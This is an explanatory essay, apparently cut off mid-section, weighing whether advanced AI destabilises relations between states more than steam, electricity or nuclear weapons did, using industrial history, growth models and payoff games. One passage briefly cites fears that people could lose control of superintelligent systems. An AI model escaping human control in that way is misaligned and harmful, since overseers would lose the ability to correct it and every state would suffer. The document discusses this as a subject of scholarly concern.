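# Advanced AI, geopolitical stability and the nuclear analogy

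## The question and the terms it turns on

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work that until recently only people could do, such as writing computer code, translating, planning and solving mathematical problems. Firms buy it because it saves labour and time. Governments want it for the same reason, and because many officials believe that the country with the best AI will be the strongest. That belief matters even if it is wrong, because the two leading states in AI development, the United States and China, are rivals with nuclear weapons.

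The question is whether AI would disturb relations between states more than earlier cost-reducing technologies or nuclear weapons did. Cost-reducing technologies, such as the shipping container, mainly reduce the labour, capital or time needed to produce the same goods or services. Some are also general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. Steam power and electricity are examples, and AI seems to be becoming one. Nuclear weapons reduced only the cost of destruction. People who compare AI to electricity will expect it to make some countries richer than others over several decades, while those who compare it to nuclear weapons will expect crises, threats of retaliation and treaties about who may own what.

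Both pictures have powerful supporters. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that the nuclear comparison has won out over electricity, the Industrial Revolution and dozens of other candidates. It quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who in February 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Company leaders disagree publicly about the comparison. On 20 January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell advanced processors to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In April the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a version of the remark to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who called the comparison "lunacy" and said the same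 logic might as well be applied to electricity. Both men have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Huang sells the chips and Amodei's firm competes with the Chinese laboratories that would buy them.

Donald Trump expressed both views in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026. The Industrial Revolution had no single winner, yet he said both that AI could become "bigger than the industrial revolution" and that whoever wins AI wins, as Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* reported.

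### What "destabilising" can mean

People who call AI destabilising may mean that it makes war more likely, that it speeds up changes in the rank of states, or that it weakens the rules and institutions through which states deal with one another. Writers often fail to separate these meanings. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, acknowledges that "international security" has no agreed definition and uses a deliberately broad one that includes both peace and stability. That breadth is reasonable in a survey, but a comparison of AI with steam engines and warheads needs a more specific definition, because whether AI counts as destabilising depends on which meaning is used.

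A technology can make war both more destructive and less likely. Many strategists believe nuclear weapons did this for the states that own them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) criticize this view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, arguing that nuclear deterrence is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run and that its success so far has made governments complacent.

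Countries can change rank without war. One may overtake another over fifty years because its economy grows faster. The research organisation RAND looked at growth projections for AI in *What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What It Can* (2025) and concluded that, at face value, they point to wider gaps in growth and in the power that depends on it. Wider gaps need not change the ranking, because the country pulling ahead may already be the leader. Strategists worry more about a sudden, forced change, in which one state gains so large a lead that it can impose its will on all the others. Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage.

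Rules and institutions can decay while war stays unlikely and the ranking of states by power does not change. If forged evidence became so easy to produce that no government trusted the inspections behind an arms treaty, the treaty would no longer be useful, even though no state had gained or lost power relative to the others.

It therefore helps to reserve the word "destabilising" for changes that make war between major states more likely, or that suddenly and forcibly alter who holds power among them, and to describe weaker rules simply as weaker rules. Proof that AI will make China richer than the United States, or the reverse, would show a change of rank, but showing that this change makes war more likely would need a further argument.

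### States, weapons and kinds of AI

No authority stands above states to enforce their promises or rescue them, so each watches how strong the others are. The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among them. Economic strength counts because a government can, given time, turn factories, tax revenue and engineers into armed forces. Pruet and colleagues read history as showing that general-purpose advances and long-run economic shifts have often moved the global balance more than particular weapons have. Their examples include the marine chronometer, which they describe as a product of commercial navigation. It let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

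A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. The second state responds, the first takes the response as confirmation of its fears, and both end up poorer and no more secure, though neither wanted a fight. Missile defence is a standard example. A state builds it for protection, but it leaves a rival's missiles less able to deter an attack.

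Security dilemmas feed arms races, in which rivals build up weapons against each other. A technology race is a broader competition to develop a technology first, whatever its use. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and found that scholars tend to avoid calling AI competition as a whole an "arms race" because AI is not a specific weapon system. But they accept that a technology race can include an arms race in military uses of AI.

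Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. A state can do this by threatening punishment or by making sure that an attack would fail. Deterrence between nuclear powers relies mainly on the threat of punishment, which requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Even a strike that destroyed 95 of a rival's 100 warheads would leave five that could be used against the attacker's cities. Missile submarines make retaliation harder to prevent because they are difficult to find, and according to Pruet and colleagues, three NATO countries and Russia treat that difficulty as central to their deterrence. Two states are in a condition of mutual assured destruction (MAD) when each could destroy the other even after being struck first.

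Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, and superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Neither term has a sharp boundary. Rendall and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have shortened considerably since, and a few authors maintain that AGI is already here. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they also cite, doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of it. His doubt matters because the claims that most liken AI to the bomb are nearly all about superintelligence or the moment just before it. The AI that firms pay for now is more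 like a cost-reducing technology with some alarming side uses.

### The argument in four steps

One line of reasoning starts from the difference between weapons and tools and ends with a fairly reassuring view of AI:

1. A weapon's value lies in war or in the threat of war.
2. AI's value lies largely in peacetime production.
3. Cheaper production alone gives rivals little reason to fight.
4. So AI's distinct geopolitical danger arises mainly where war is possible.

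Apart from prestige, a nuclear warhead would be of no use to a state in a world without war. This opening step is close to a truism, since a warhead produces no income and a state wants one because someone might attack it or because it might want to frighten someone.

A firm that cuts its costs with AI, by contrast, gains at once, and would gain even in a world without armies. Pruet and colleagues make the related point that a nation that leads in AI has reason to preserve its lead even when defence is not a concern. But step 2 needs the word "largely", because AI may have most of its value in production and still give its owner a military capability at little extra cost. Klyman and Piliero (2024) observe in *AI and the A-bomb* that a country can run nuclear power stations without the processes needed for a bomb, whereas no special mode separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A system that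 helps chemists to find new drugs could also help a terrorist to make a neurotoxin.

The argument could most easily fail at its claim that cheaper production alone gives rivals little reason to fight. One country's cheaper goods benefit its customers abroad, and both sides would lose that trade in a war. Rendall and colleagues, who are on the whole alarmed about AI, accept that rapid growth might ease tensions and largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. But governments also care whether a rival gains more than they do, and factories built for trade can later supply an army. The word "alone" allows for this objection, since cheaper production would frighten a neighbour only because of what the neighbour thinks the extra wealth will pay for.

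The conclusion is narrower than it may sound, because "distinct" leaves out troubles that AI shares with every earlier labour-saving invention, such as unemployment in the trades it replaces. How much "where war is possible" excludes depends on how strictly it is read. If it covers any two states that might conceivably fight, it excludes almost none. Read more strictly, it separates pairs of states such as France and Germany, whose governments do not plan for war against each other, from pairs such as the United States and China, whose governments do. On the strict reading, the argument implies that France has little to fear from German AI beyond commercial competition, and that the danger between the United States and China comes through the places where they might already fight. The most obvious of these is Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose disputed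 status worried people well before anyone spoke of an AI race.

### Three replies

The argument is plausible, but its conclusion does not strictly follow from the three premises. The premises do not cover how quickly AI changes the strength of states, the weapons states already have, or harm short of war. Critics object on each of these points.

One objection is that AI may shift power too fast. Analysts since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth, and AI could speed up a shift in power if AI systems came to do most of the work of improving AI, with each generation speeding up the next. Theorists call this an intelligence explosion. Pruet and colleagues show why the pace matters with a simple case of two nations, one ahead and one permanently behind. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the nation that is behind loses by attacking and can tolerate not attacking. If they arrive abruptly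 and bring decisive advantage, waiting may look worse than war, and a preventive attack to stop the rival from becoming stronger begins to make sense. The claim about cheaper production may therefore fail for a very fast technology, even if it holds for slow ones. Rendall and colleagues take the danger seriously but give good reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to picture either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Some strategists propose that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects, an approach they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

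AI may also undo nuclear deterrence. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the "wonder-weapons" forecasters imagine, including a cyberattack that completely disarms the enemy and a means of locating its nuclear arsenal. Fearon answers that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. But nobody need set out to build such a weapon, which is awkward for the four-step argument. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would have many civilian uses. No breakthrough is confirmed, but superconductors are also extremely sensitive to the magnetic traces of metal hulls, and Pruet and colleagues note that success would make them more practical to deploy for detecting submarines.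 In their thought experiment, AI speeds up undersea sensing tenfold, so that a decade of research yields a century of progress, while navies still plan for submarines to serve for decades. A peacetime discovery could therefore make war thinkable between two states that had ruled it out. This does not refute the conclusion that AI's danger arises mainly where war is possible, but it makes that conclusion much less reassuring, because AI could itself make war possible in more places.

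The last objection is to the conclusion itself, since AI may do damage without war. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* is sceptical of the "wonder weapon" idea and focuses instead on information warfare, where the harms are hard to see and leaders feel less urgency about controls. Gibbons adds that private actors could misuse models that companies have released, for instance in cyberattacks on infrastructure. Rendall and colleagues fear that people could lose control of superintelligent systems altogether, which would harm every state whether or not they were at odds with each other. How far such harms count as geopolitical is debatable, since shutting down a hospital's computers alters relations between states when a government does it to a rival, but not when a criminal does it.

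Diplomats have so far found the military dangers easier to discuss. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Even if both sides keep to it, it would apply only to military uses of AI. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in the same city that week, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

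## How cheaper production has shifted power between states, and whether AI would do so faster

Cheaper production shifted power between states long before AI, and some of the states that lost power also lost their independence. This history weakens the claim that cheaper production alone gives rivals little reason to fight. Factories did not cause the wars of the industrial age by themselves, but a country could become much weaker than its neighbours without making any particular mistake, because they had learned to make more with the same number of workers. AI would be more destabilising than steam or electricity if it shifted power much faster or much more unevenly.

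### From lower costs to armed strength

Cheaper production strengthens a state in several steps. When a machine lets fewer workers make the same cloth or steel, the others can make something else, so the country's total output rises. The government can then collect more revenue without raising tax rates. If output doubles and the state keeps taking a tenth of it, the treasury has twice as much to spend. A rival whose output has stayed the same must take a fifth to keep up, which its taxpayers may not accept. Some of the extra money buys warships and guns, which the same factories also make more cheaply. Other governments see the fleet and adjust their policies, often before any fighting starts.

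The first step alone can take most of a century. Steam engines at first only pumped water out of flooded mines, and they became a general source of power for factories, railways and naval ships only in the early nineteenth century (Ding and Dafoe, 2021). *Engines of Power*, the 2021 paper, cites Robert Fogel's study of American railways, which concluded that they made no overwhelming difference to what the economy could produce. Their military value was clearer. Prussia beat France in 1870 partly because trains and an efficient military telegraph let it mobilise a mass army quickly.

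Electricity affected military power mainly through factories. Electric motors supplied just under 5 per cent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent by 1919. A factory with a motor on each machine could arrange its machines in the order of the work, which made mass production practical. Britain owned 154 military aeroplanes when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity for this surge, which slightly overstates its role, since the government was also spending more than ever. Still, officials treated electric power as a scarce military resource. The American War Industries Board restricted civilian use in the main industrial centres so that arms makers could have more.

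Michael Beckley, whose research Ding and Dafoe use, studied hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that more productive economies tended to have more effective armed forces. A richer state does not automatically fight better, because it may spend its money on other things or spend it badly on defence. The correlation also does not prove that productivity was the cause, because productive countries usually have better schools and administration too.

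### Britain, Germany and the United States

Britain was still the world's largest manufacturer in 1880. Over the next three decades the United States overtook it, and Germany either overtook it or came close, depending on the source. The shares of world output below come from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. The figures for industrialisation per head are from the economic historian Paul Bairoch, reprinted in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, and use a scale where Britain in 1900 equals 100.

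| | Share of world manufacturing, 1880 | Share, 1900 | Industrialisation per head, 1880 | Per head, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.9% | 18.5% | 87 | 115 |
| Germany | 8.5% | 13.2% | 25 | 85 |
| United States | 14.7% | 23.6% | 38 | 126 |

Britain's industrial output per head rose by about a third between 1880 and 1913, and an ordinary British family had more manufactured goods at the end of that period than at the beginning. But Britain lost ground relative to Germany and the United States, where output per head more than tripled. British ministers could have accepted this if they cared only about living standards, but they also had to plan for a naval war in the North Sea.

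All such numbers are rough. In a different set of estimates, from Fordham University, Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 31.8 per cent in 1870 to 14.0 per cent in 1913, while the United States' share rose from 23.3 to 35.8 per cent. Germany's rose from 13.2 to 15.7 per cent, although another Fordham table gives 17.7 per cent for 1913. These figures cannot be combined with the ones above because the two sets start from quite different totals. Both sets show the same direction of change, and a larger rise for the United States than for Germany.

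Broadberry and Burhop's *Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II* found that output per worker in manufacturing was broadly similar in the two countries from 1871 to 1938. Germany had a substantial lead in heavy industry, which makes guns and armour plate, so Britain must have been ahead in lighter trades. Much of Germany's gain in total output therefore came from having more people in factories, as its population grew and workers left the farms. This complicates the idea that a country rises because it has a technology that makes things cheaper, since the technology was available to both countries and the change was in the share of each workforce that used it.

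The United States gained more ground on Britain than Germany did, but Britain went to war with Germany and not with the United States. A shift in relative strength is therefore not enough by itself to cause a war, though it sometimes makes a rival's promises harder to believe.

### Industrial goods and colonial conquest

The industrial age was much worse for countries outside Europe and North America. According to Macmillan's figures, China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1750 to 6.2 per cent in 1900, while the share of what are now India and Pakistan fell from 24.5 per cent to 1.7 per cent. These shares shrank partly because other countries' output grew. But Bairoch's figures for manufacturing output per head also fell between 1750 and 1913, from 8 to 3 in China and from 7 to 2 in India.

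Cheap industrial goods also made conquest easier. In 1885 a British expedition up the Nile reached Khartoum too late to save General Gordon from the forces of the Mahdi, the religious leader who had taken over most of Sudan. When Britain and Egypt returned in the 1890s, their engineers built a railway across the desert, bypassing a long bend in the river, and trains carried food, ammunition and disassembled gunboats. At Omdurman in September 1898, their army, equipped with machine guns, modern artillery and those gunboats, killed roughly 10,000 Sudanese in a few hours and lost about fifty men. Sudan was then under foreign rule for more than half a century.

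This case is a problem for the reassuring argument about AI. Rails and locomotives were civilian products, and their makers would have sold them even in a world without armies. Britain and the Mahdist state were already enemies, but a war between them had been difficult and expensive until cheap transport made it affordable.

Rob Wiblin's interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* describes how the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Tokyo Bay with steam-powered warships in 1853 and, by the threat of force alone, made Japan open itself to trade. Japan had deliberately limited its technological development for centuries. Within fifteen years it had a new government and was rushing to industrialise. Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, concludes that technology creates new options and that military and economic competition pushes societies to take them. On that view,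 a country cannot safely ignore a cost-reducing technology merely because it is content with its current standard of living.

### Why spread can matter more than invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the largest gains from general-purpose technologies come from spreading them through the whole economy, and that the country that does this best need not be the one that invented the technology or leads the most glamorous industry. He disputes the usual account, in which a country rises by dominating an important new industry, such as cotton or chemicals, and collecting the profits before others catch up. Before 1914, Germany had a better chemical industry than the United States and arguably better scientists, but the United States was better at introducing machine methods into many trades, partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.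 Ding sees something similar in the 1980s, when Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but the United States spread computers more widely through its economy.

A country that adopted electric motors early gained almost nothing from being early if its factories kept their old layout. Replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor saved very little energy. The motor still turned the same long shafts and belts, and the machines still had to stand wherever the shafts ran. The savings came once owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, which also required better machine tools and people who understood electrical equipment. This is why the first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s but the full effect on productivity in American factories came only in the 1920s.

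Ding's account fits the American case well, but a growing population, cheap land and plenty of coal and oil could also help explain the rise of the United States. With only a few historical cases, it is hard to say how much each factor contributed. The theory does explain why Germany's lead in laboratories was not enough. For AI, it suggests that whether hospitals, factories and tax offices can use the technology matters somewhat more than which company currently has the best model.

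### How slowly electricity changed armed forces

*Engines of Power* applies the same reasoning to armies and navies. Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies affect military strength through many small improvements and higher industrial output, with the largest effects coming only after a long delay. Their industrial dependency hypothesis is that such a technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology.

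People at the time expected electricity to become a devastating weapon instead. The inventor of the Gatling gun imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch and so bring peace to the world. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 waves of electricity would flash over hundreds of miles and consume everything in their path. As late as the 1930s the British Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into rumours of a German death ray. He thought such a weapon unlikely and proposed working on detecting aircraft by radio. Radar became one of the most important military uses of electricity in the Second World War.

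Before 1914, electricity gave armed forces searchlights, faster and more accurate gunnery, and above all better communications. Even experts missed the importance of communications. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ten years later, British listeners were tracking German ships by their radio traffic, and British codebreakers later read the Zimmermann telegram, which helped to bring the United States into the war.

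Even the first navies to adopt radio took years to use it fully. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914. Germany did not fully equip its air force with radios until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to bring it fully into its operations, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Radio would let headquarters send orders to captains who had previously made their own decisions at sea.

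Ding and Dafoe test the industrial dependency hypothesis by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military sponsored research, trained scientists, tested equipment and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to learn from them. But Russia had no leading electrical firms and too few skilled workers, and its engineers relied on foreign suppliers for important components such as high-voltage transformers. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones. Russian units sent their marching orders without proper encryption, and the Germans read them and took about 100,000 prisoners.

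Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether general backwardness explains all this, since Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects. Submarines were as new and disruptive as electrical equipment but needed a much narrower set of skills. Russia had eighteen diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched their foreign counterparts. If general poverty or conservative admirals had been the problem, Russia should have lagged in submarines as well. The comparison is clever but imperfect, since the Russian submarines depended on German engines and suffered when the supply stopped. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case can support only a limited conclusion.

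They still draw a prediction from it. If modern AI began with the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects could take until around the 2050s. They also expect a broad supply of AI engineers to be more useful to armed forces than a few star researchers. Perry World House reaches a compatible view of AGI by different reasoning. It regards AGI as an information technology that would have no military effect until someone integrated it with hardware or infrastructure.

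The date is less certain than the reasoning. Ding and Dafoe wrote before the public had used a modern chatbot, and they mention evidence that successive general-purpose technologies have taken less time to raise productivity. Electricity needed power stations, cables and often new buildings, whereas an AI model can reach millions of existing computers on the day of its release. But software does not remove the kind of resistance shown by the American captains who opposed radio even though they had the equipment.

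### The argument that AI will be different

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that forty-year timetables will not apply. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. On that timescale, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev over Cuba.

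MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument begins with the number of researchers. The world's human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. In early 2025 the computing power used to train leading AI models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were making each unit of it about three times as productive, so effective training power was rising more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that, as a result, the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold each year. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would increase the number of AI "researchers" the world could run 25-fold a year. This has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share of it. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined, which they think is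 likely within two decades and possible much sooner, total research effort starts to grow at roughly the same rate as AI's contribution.

More researchers do not produce progress in proportion. Some duplicate one another's work, and easy discoveries come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

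Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, so that doubling the researchers less than doubles the progress, and β at 2.4, so that progress becomes harder as technology advances. In the equation, technology's long-run growth rate is λ/β times that of research effort. If effort grows 4 per cent a year, technology grows 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year, which is roughly the historical rate.

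A hundred years of growth at 1.25 per cent a year multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5. Doing the same in ten years takes growth of about 13 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold over the decade. In their cautious scenario, training runs stop growing once AI has matched human researchers, but research effort still rises ten-million-fold. Under the equation, that increase produces more than 300 years of progress. The margin is so wide that it makes little difference to the result whether AI capacity grows 25-fold or 10-fold a year.

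MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. Many inventions slightly speed up their own development. The first successful office photocopier, the Xerox 914 of 1959, presumably saved time for the engineers designing the next one, but the effect died out almost at once. For AI progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort would have to at least double the software's performance or efficiency. They think this is about as likely as not, but their claim of a century's progress in a decade does not depend on it.

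It depends much more on whether thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else that research needs. Chemists need reactors, and drug trials need patients, who do not fall ill or recover faster when a trial is designed by someone cleverer. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant AI labour would design far better experiments, that simulation could replace some of them, and that fields such as mathematics need hardly any. When they add laboratory work and equipment to the equation, with a weight of 30 per cent, AI effort has to grow only about 43 per cent faster to sustain the same pace. But this version of the equation assumes that enough extra thought can always compensate for fixed equipment. A laboratory with a thousand good ideas and one reactor can test them only as fast as the reactor allows. In a footnote they try a less favourable equation, in which each doubling of researchers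 adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. The ten-million-fold increase is then only just enough to produce a century of progress in a decade, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

MacAskill and Moorhouse average progress over all fields, so a century of advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. This average may be a poor guide to the balance of power, because advances in mathematics do not by themselves produce ships. A field that becomes extremely productive can also shrink as a share of the economy, as American farming did when it went from employing a large part of the workforce to producing less than one per cent of national output.

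They therefore add a second stage, an "industrial explosion", in which robots build the factories that build more robots. To explain why firms would pay for it, they give the example of a robot that costs $100,000 and works nearly all day and night. It might do five times the hours of an employee on $50,000 a year, so it would earn $250,000 a year and pay for itself in under six months. This assumes the robot is as competent as the employee, but MacAskill and Moorhouse described the general-purpose robots of 2025 as about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person". In another example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three quarters of them are used for this. The stock of factories then grows by 75 per cent every two years, or about 32 per cent a year, a rate of industrial growth that no country has sustained.

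### Whether AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They class AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations that must change how they work. Adoption is usually the slowest, especially where a mistake can kill someone. Laboratories can therefore make major advances for years while procurement rules and the need to train staff slow change in the economy. They expect the large economic effects to take decades.

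Both sides accept that AI methods have improved quickly, so a new record on a test does little to settle their disagreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the length of task that leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and inferred that AI might handle many month-long expert tasks within three to six years. In January 2026 METR, the research group that makes these measurements, reported a faster trend in *Time Horizon 1.1*, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. METR lowered its figures for recent models in March, which slows the trend somewhat, but the doubling time is still shorter than seven months. The tasks measured are mostly self-contained software tasks with a clear test of success. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, AI researchers also have to choose between research directions, coordinate with other teams and wait days for experiments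 to finish. The trend is good evidence that AI can take over more of the work of writing and testing code, but weaker evidence that it can run a research programme.

The economy has so far behaved more as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. No large country has grown at anything near 13 per cent a year because of AI, let alone 32. Even consultants' optimistic forecasts were much lower. RAND quotes a McKinsey forecast that AI could add $13 trillion of economic activity by 2030, or about 16 per cent of world output. Spread over a decade, this is roughly 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. That would be a large economic gain, but it would not alarm military planners unless one side got nearly all of it.

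None of this refutes MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose claim is about the decade after AI matches human researchers. They would also predict slow growth before then, which makes their claim hard to test in advance. The disagreement is over whether AI can speed up adoption itself. They stress that people and institutions are hard to accelerate, and give the example of American regulators who met to consider a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced. They use it to argue that governments would struggle to keep up with a technology explosion, but regulatory delays like this would also slow the explosion down.

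Their answer is competition between states. Permits and regulations can hold back factories in most countries, but if a single country waived them and grew at the fastest possible rate, it would soon have most of the world's industry. Other governments would see this coming and relax their own rules. The argument follows the same logic as the example of Perry's warships, and it is plausible for two rivals that already fear each other. It also implies that fast growth would probably be uneven at first, because one country would relax its rules before the others.

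### From growth rates to relative strength

Unevenness matters more than speed, as a simple measure makes clear. Let A and B be the strength of two countries, and let the first country's relative strength be

p = A / (A + B)

Suppose the countries start equal, so that p is 0.5, and their strength grows in line with output. If the first country grows at 5 per cent a year and the second at 2 per cent, then after five years the first country's strength, A, is 1.276 times its starting level, the second's, B, is 1.104 times, and p is 0.54. If the first grows at 30 per cent and the second at 3 per cent, then over the same period A rises to 3.71 times its starting level, B to 1.16 times, and p to 0.76. These growth rates are illustrative, and nobody has forecast them for particular countries.

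The two results differ mostly in how long they take. At 5 per cent against 2, p also reaches 0.76, but it takes about forty years. In that time the weaker country can find allies, copy the stronger one's methods, or get used to its new place. In five years it might not finish building a warship it had already ordered.

Historical data provide a check on the slower case. Applying the same formula to Fordham's manufacturing shares for the United States and Britain gives an American figure of 0.42 in 1870 and 0.72 in 1913. This implies that American output grew about 3 per cent a year faster than British output, almost exactly the gap between 5 per cent and 2. Germany's figure against Britain, from Macmillan's shares, rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between 1880 and 1900, at a slightly larger annual gap. A difference of about three percentage points, sustained for decades, was therefore enough to change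 the ranking of the great powers. AI could do the same without an intelligence explosion if one country consistently adopted it better than another.

Very fast growth that both countries share would do much less. If one grew at 30 per cent a year and the other at 27, p would be only 0.53 after five years, slightly lower than in the ordinary case of 5 against 2. If only one side made a century of progress in a decade, growing at 13 per cent a year while the other stayed at 1.25, p would be 0.63 after five years and 0.75 after ten. That shift would be far faster than either Germany's or the United States' gains on Britain.

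The measure equates output with strength, which the Russian army's defeat at Tannenberg shows to be unsafe, and it leaves out allies, geography and nuclear weapons. It is useful mainly for showing that a forecast of rapid world growth implies nothing about the balance of power unless one also knows how the growth will be divided between states.

Most of the evidence suggests that AI would concentrate power in the states that already lead. RAND observes that the computing power, the investing companies and the strong computer science departments are mostly in the existing superpowers, and concludes that AI is unlikely to let a middle power leap to the top rank. It cites a PwC study in which China's productivity gain from AI could be more than nine times Latin America's. A gap that large would leave most countries further behind the United States and China, but might barely change the balance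 between those two. That balance matters more for the risk of war between major states than their lead over other countries.

Some scholars instead expect AI to level differences between states. Daniel Drezner has argued that general-purpose technologies spread quickly from leaders to laggards because private firms develop them and the fixed costs are low, and Michael Horowitz has described a similar possibility for military AI. Falling prices lend this view some support, since a poor country can now afford AI that only rich firms were buying a few years ago. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the cost of running a model at least as good as the GPT-3.5 of late 2022 fell about 500-fold in under three years, from $20 to $0.04 per million tokens (word fragments).

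Ding and Dafoe would say that a state can have cheap access to AI without having adopted it, just as an army can own one dynamo without being electrified. A state that rents its AI from foreign companies also depends on their governments for permission to keep using it. Before the First World War, Russia imported the transformers and measuring instruments it could not make. When the war cut off those imports in 1914, its own industry could not replace them, even with government help.

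## Gains in peacetime and gains in war

If a government measures its strength relative to a rival's, every gain by the rival is a loss. Most people do not think about trade this way, since cheaper goods also benefit customers abroad. Whether a government should think this way depends on what it expects the rival to do with the extra strength, and the answer is different for weapons than for technologies that bring benefits in peacetime.

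### Two games

Theorists often describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives a simple version. Two countries each own goods worth ten units. Weapons cost one unit, and a country with more weapons than its neighbour takes all its neighbour's goods. In each cell below, the first number is A's gain or loss and the second is B's.

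| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| A arms | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B does not arm, A gains 9 by arming. If B does arm, A loses 1 by arming and 10 by not arming. So A arms in either case, and B reasons the same way. Both therefore lose 1, and neither becomes stronger relative to the other.

Suppose a country gets a benefit of 5 if it adopts a technology and 3 if it does not, whatever the other country does.

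| | B does not adopt | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A does not adopt | 3, 3 | 3, 5 |
| A adopts | 5, 3 | 5, 5 |

Both countries adopt, just as both armed in the first game, but here each is two units better off than if neither had. Someone who saw only two governments hurrying to acquire something could not tell which game they were playing. But an agreement to hold back would leave each country one unit better off in the first game and two units worse off in the second.

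*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a related distinction, arguing that a race needs a finishing line, which a decisive strategic advantage would provide and economic growth does not ("there is no GDP race"). The paper then sets out how people who want their country to race to AGI value the possible outcomes: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for being left behind. Only the order matters. This order makes AGI a prisoner's dilemma, because two countries that both race do worse than two that both wait. People who compare AI to electricity would rank mutual racing above mutual restraint.

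### When a rival's gain becomes a loss

In the second game, each government cares only about its own payoff. To add a concern for relative gains, suppose each government instead values an outcome at its own payoff minus w times its rival's. A government ignores its rival's payoff if w is 0 and cares only about the gap between the two payoffs if w is 1.

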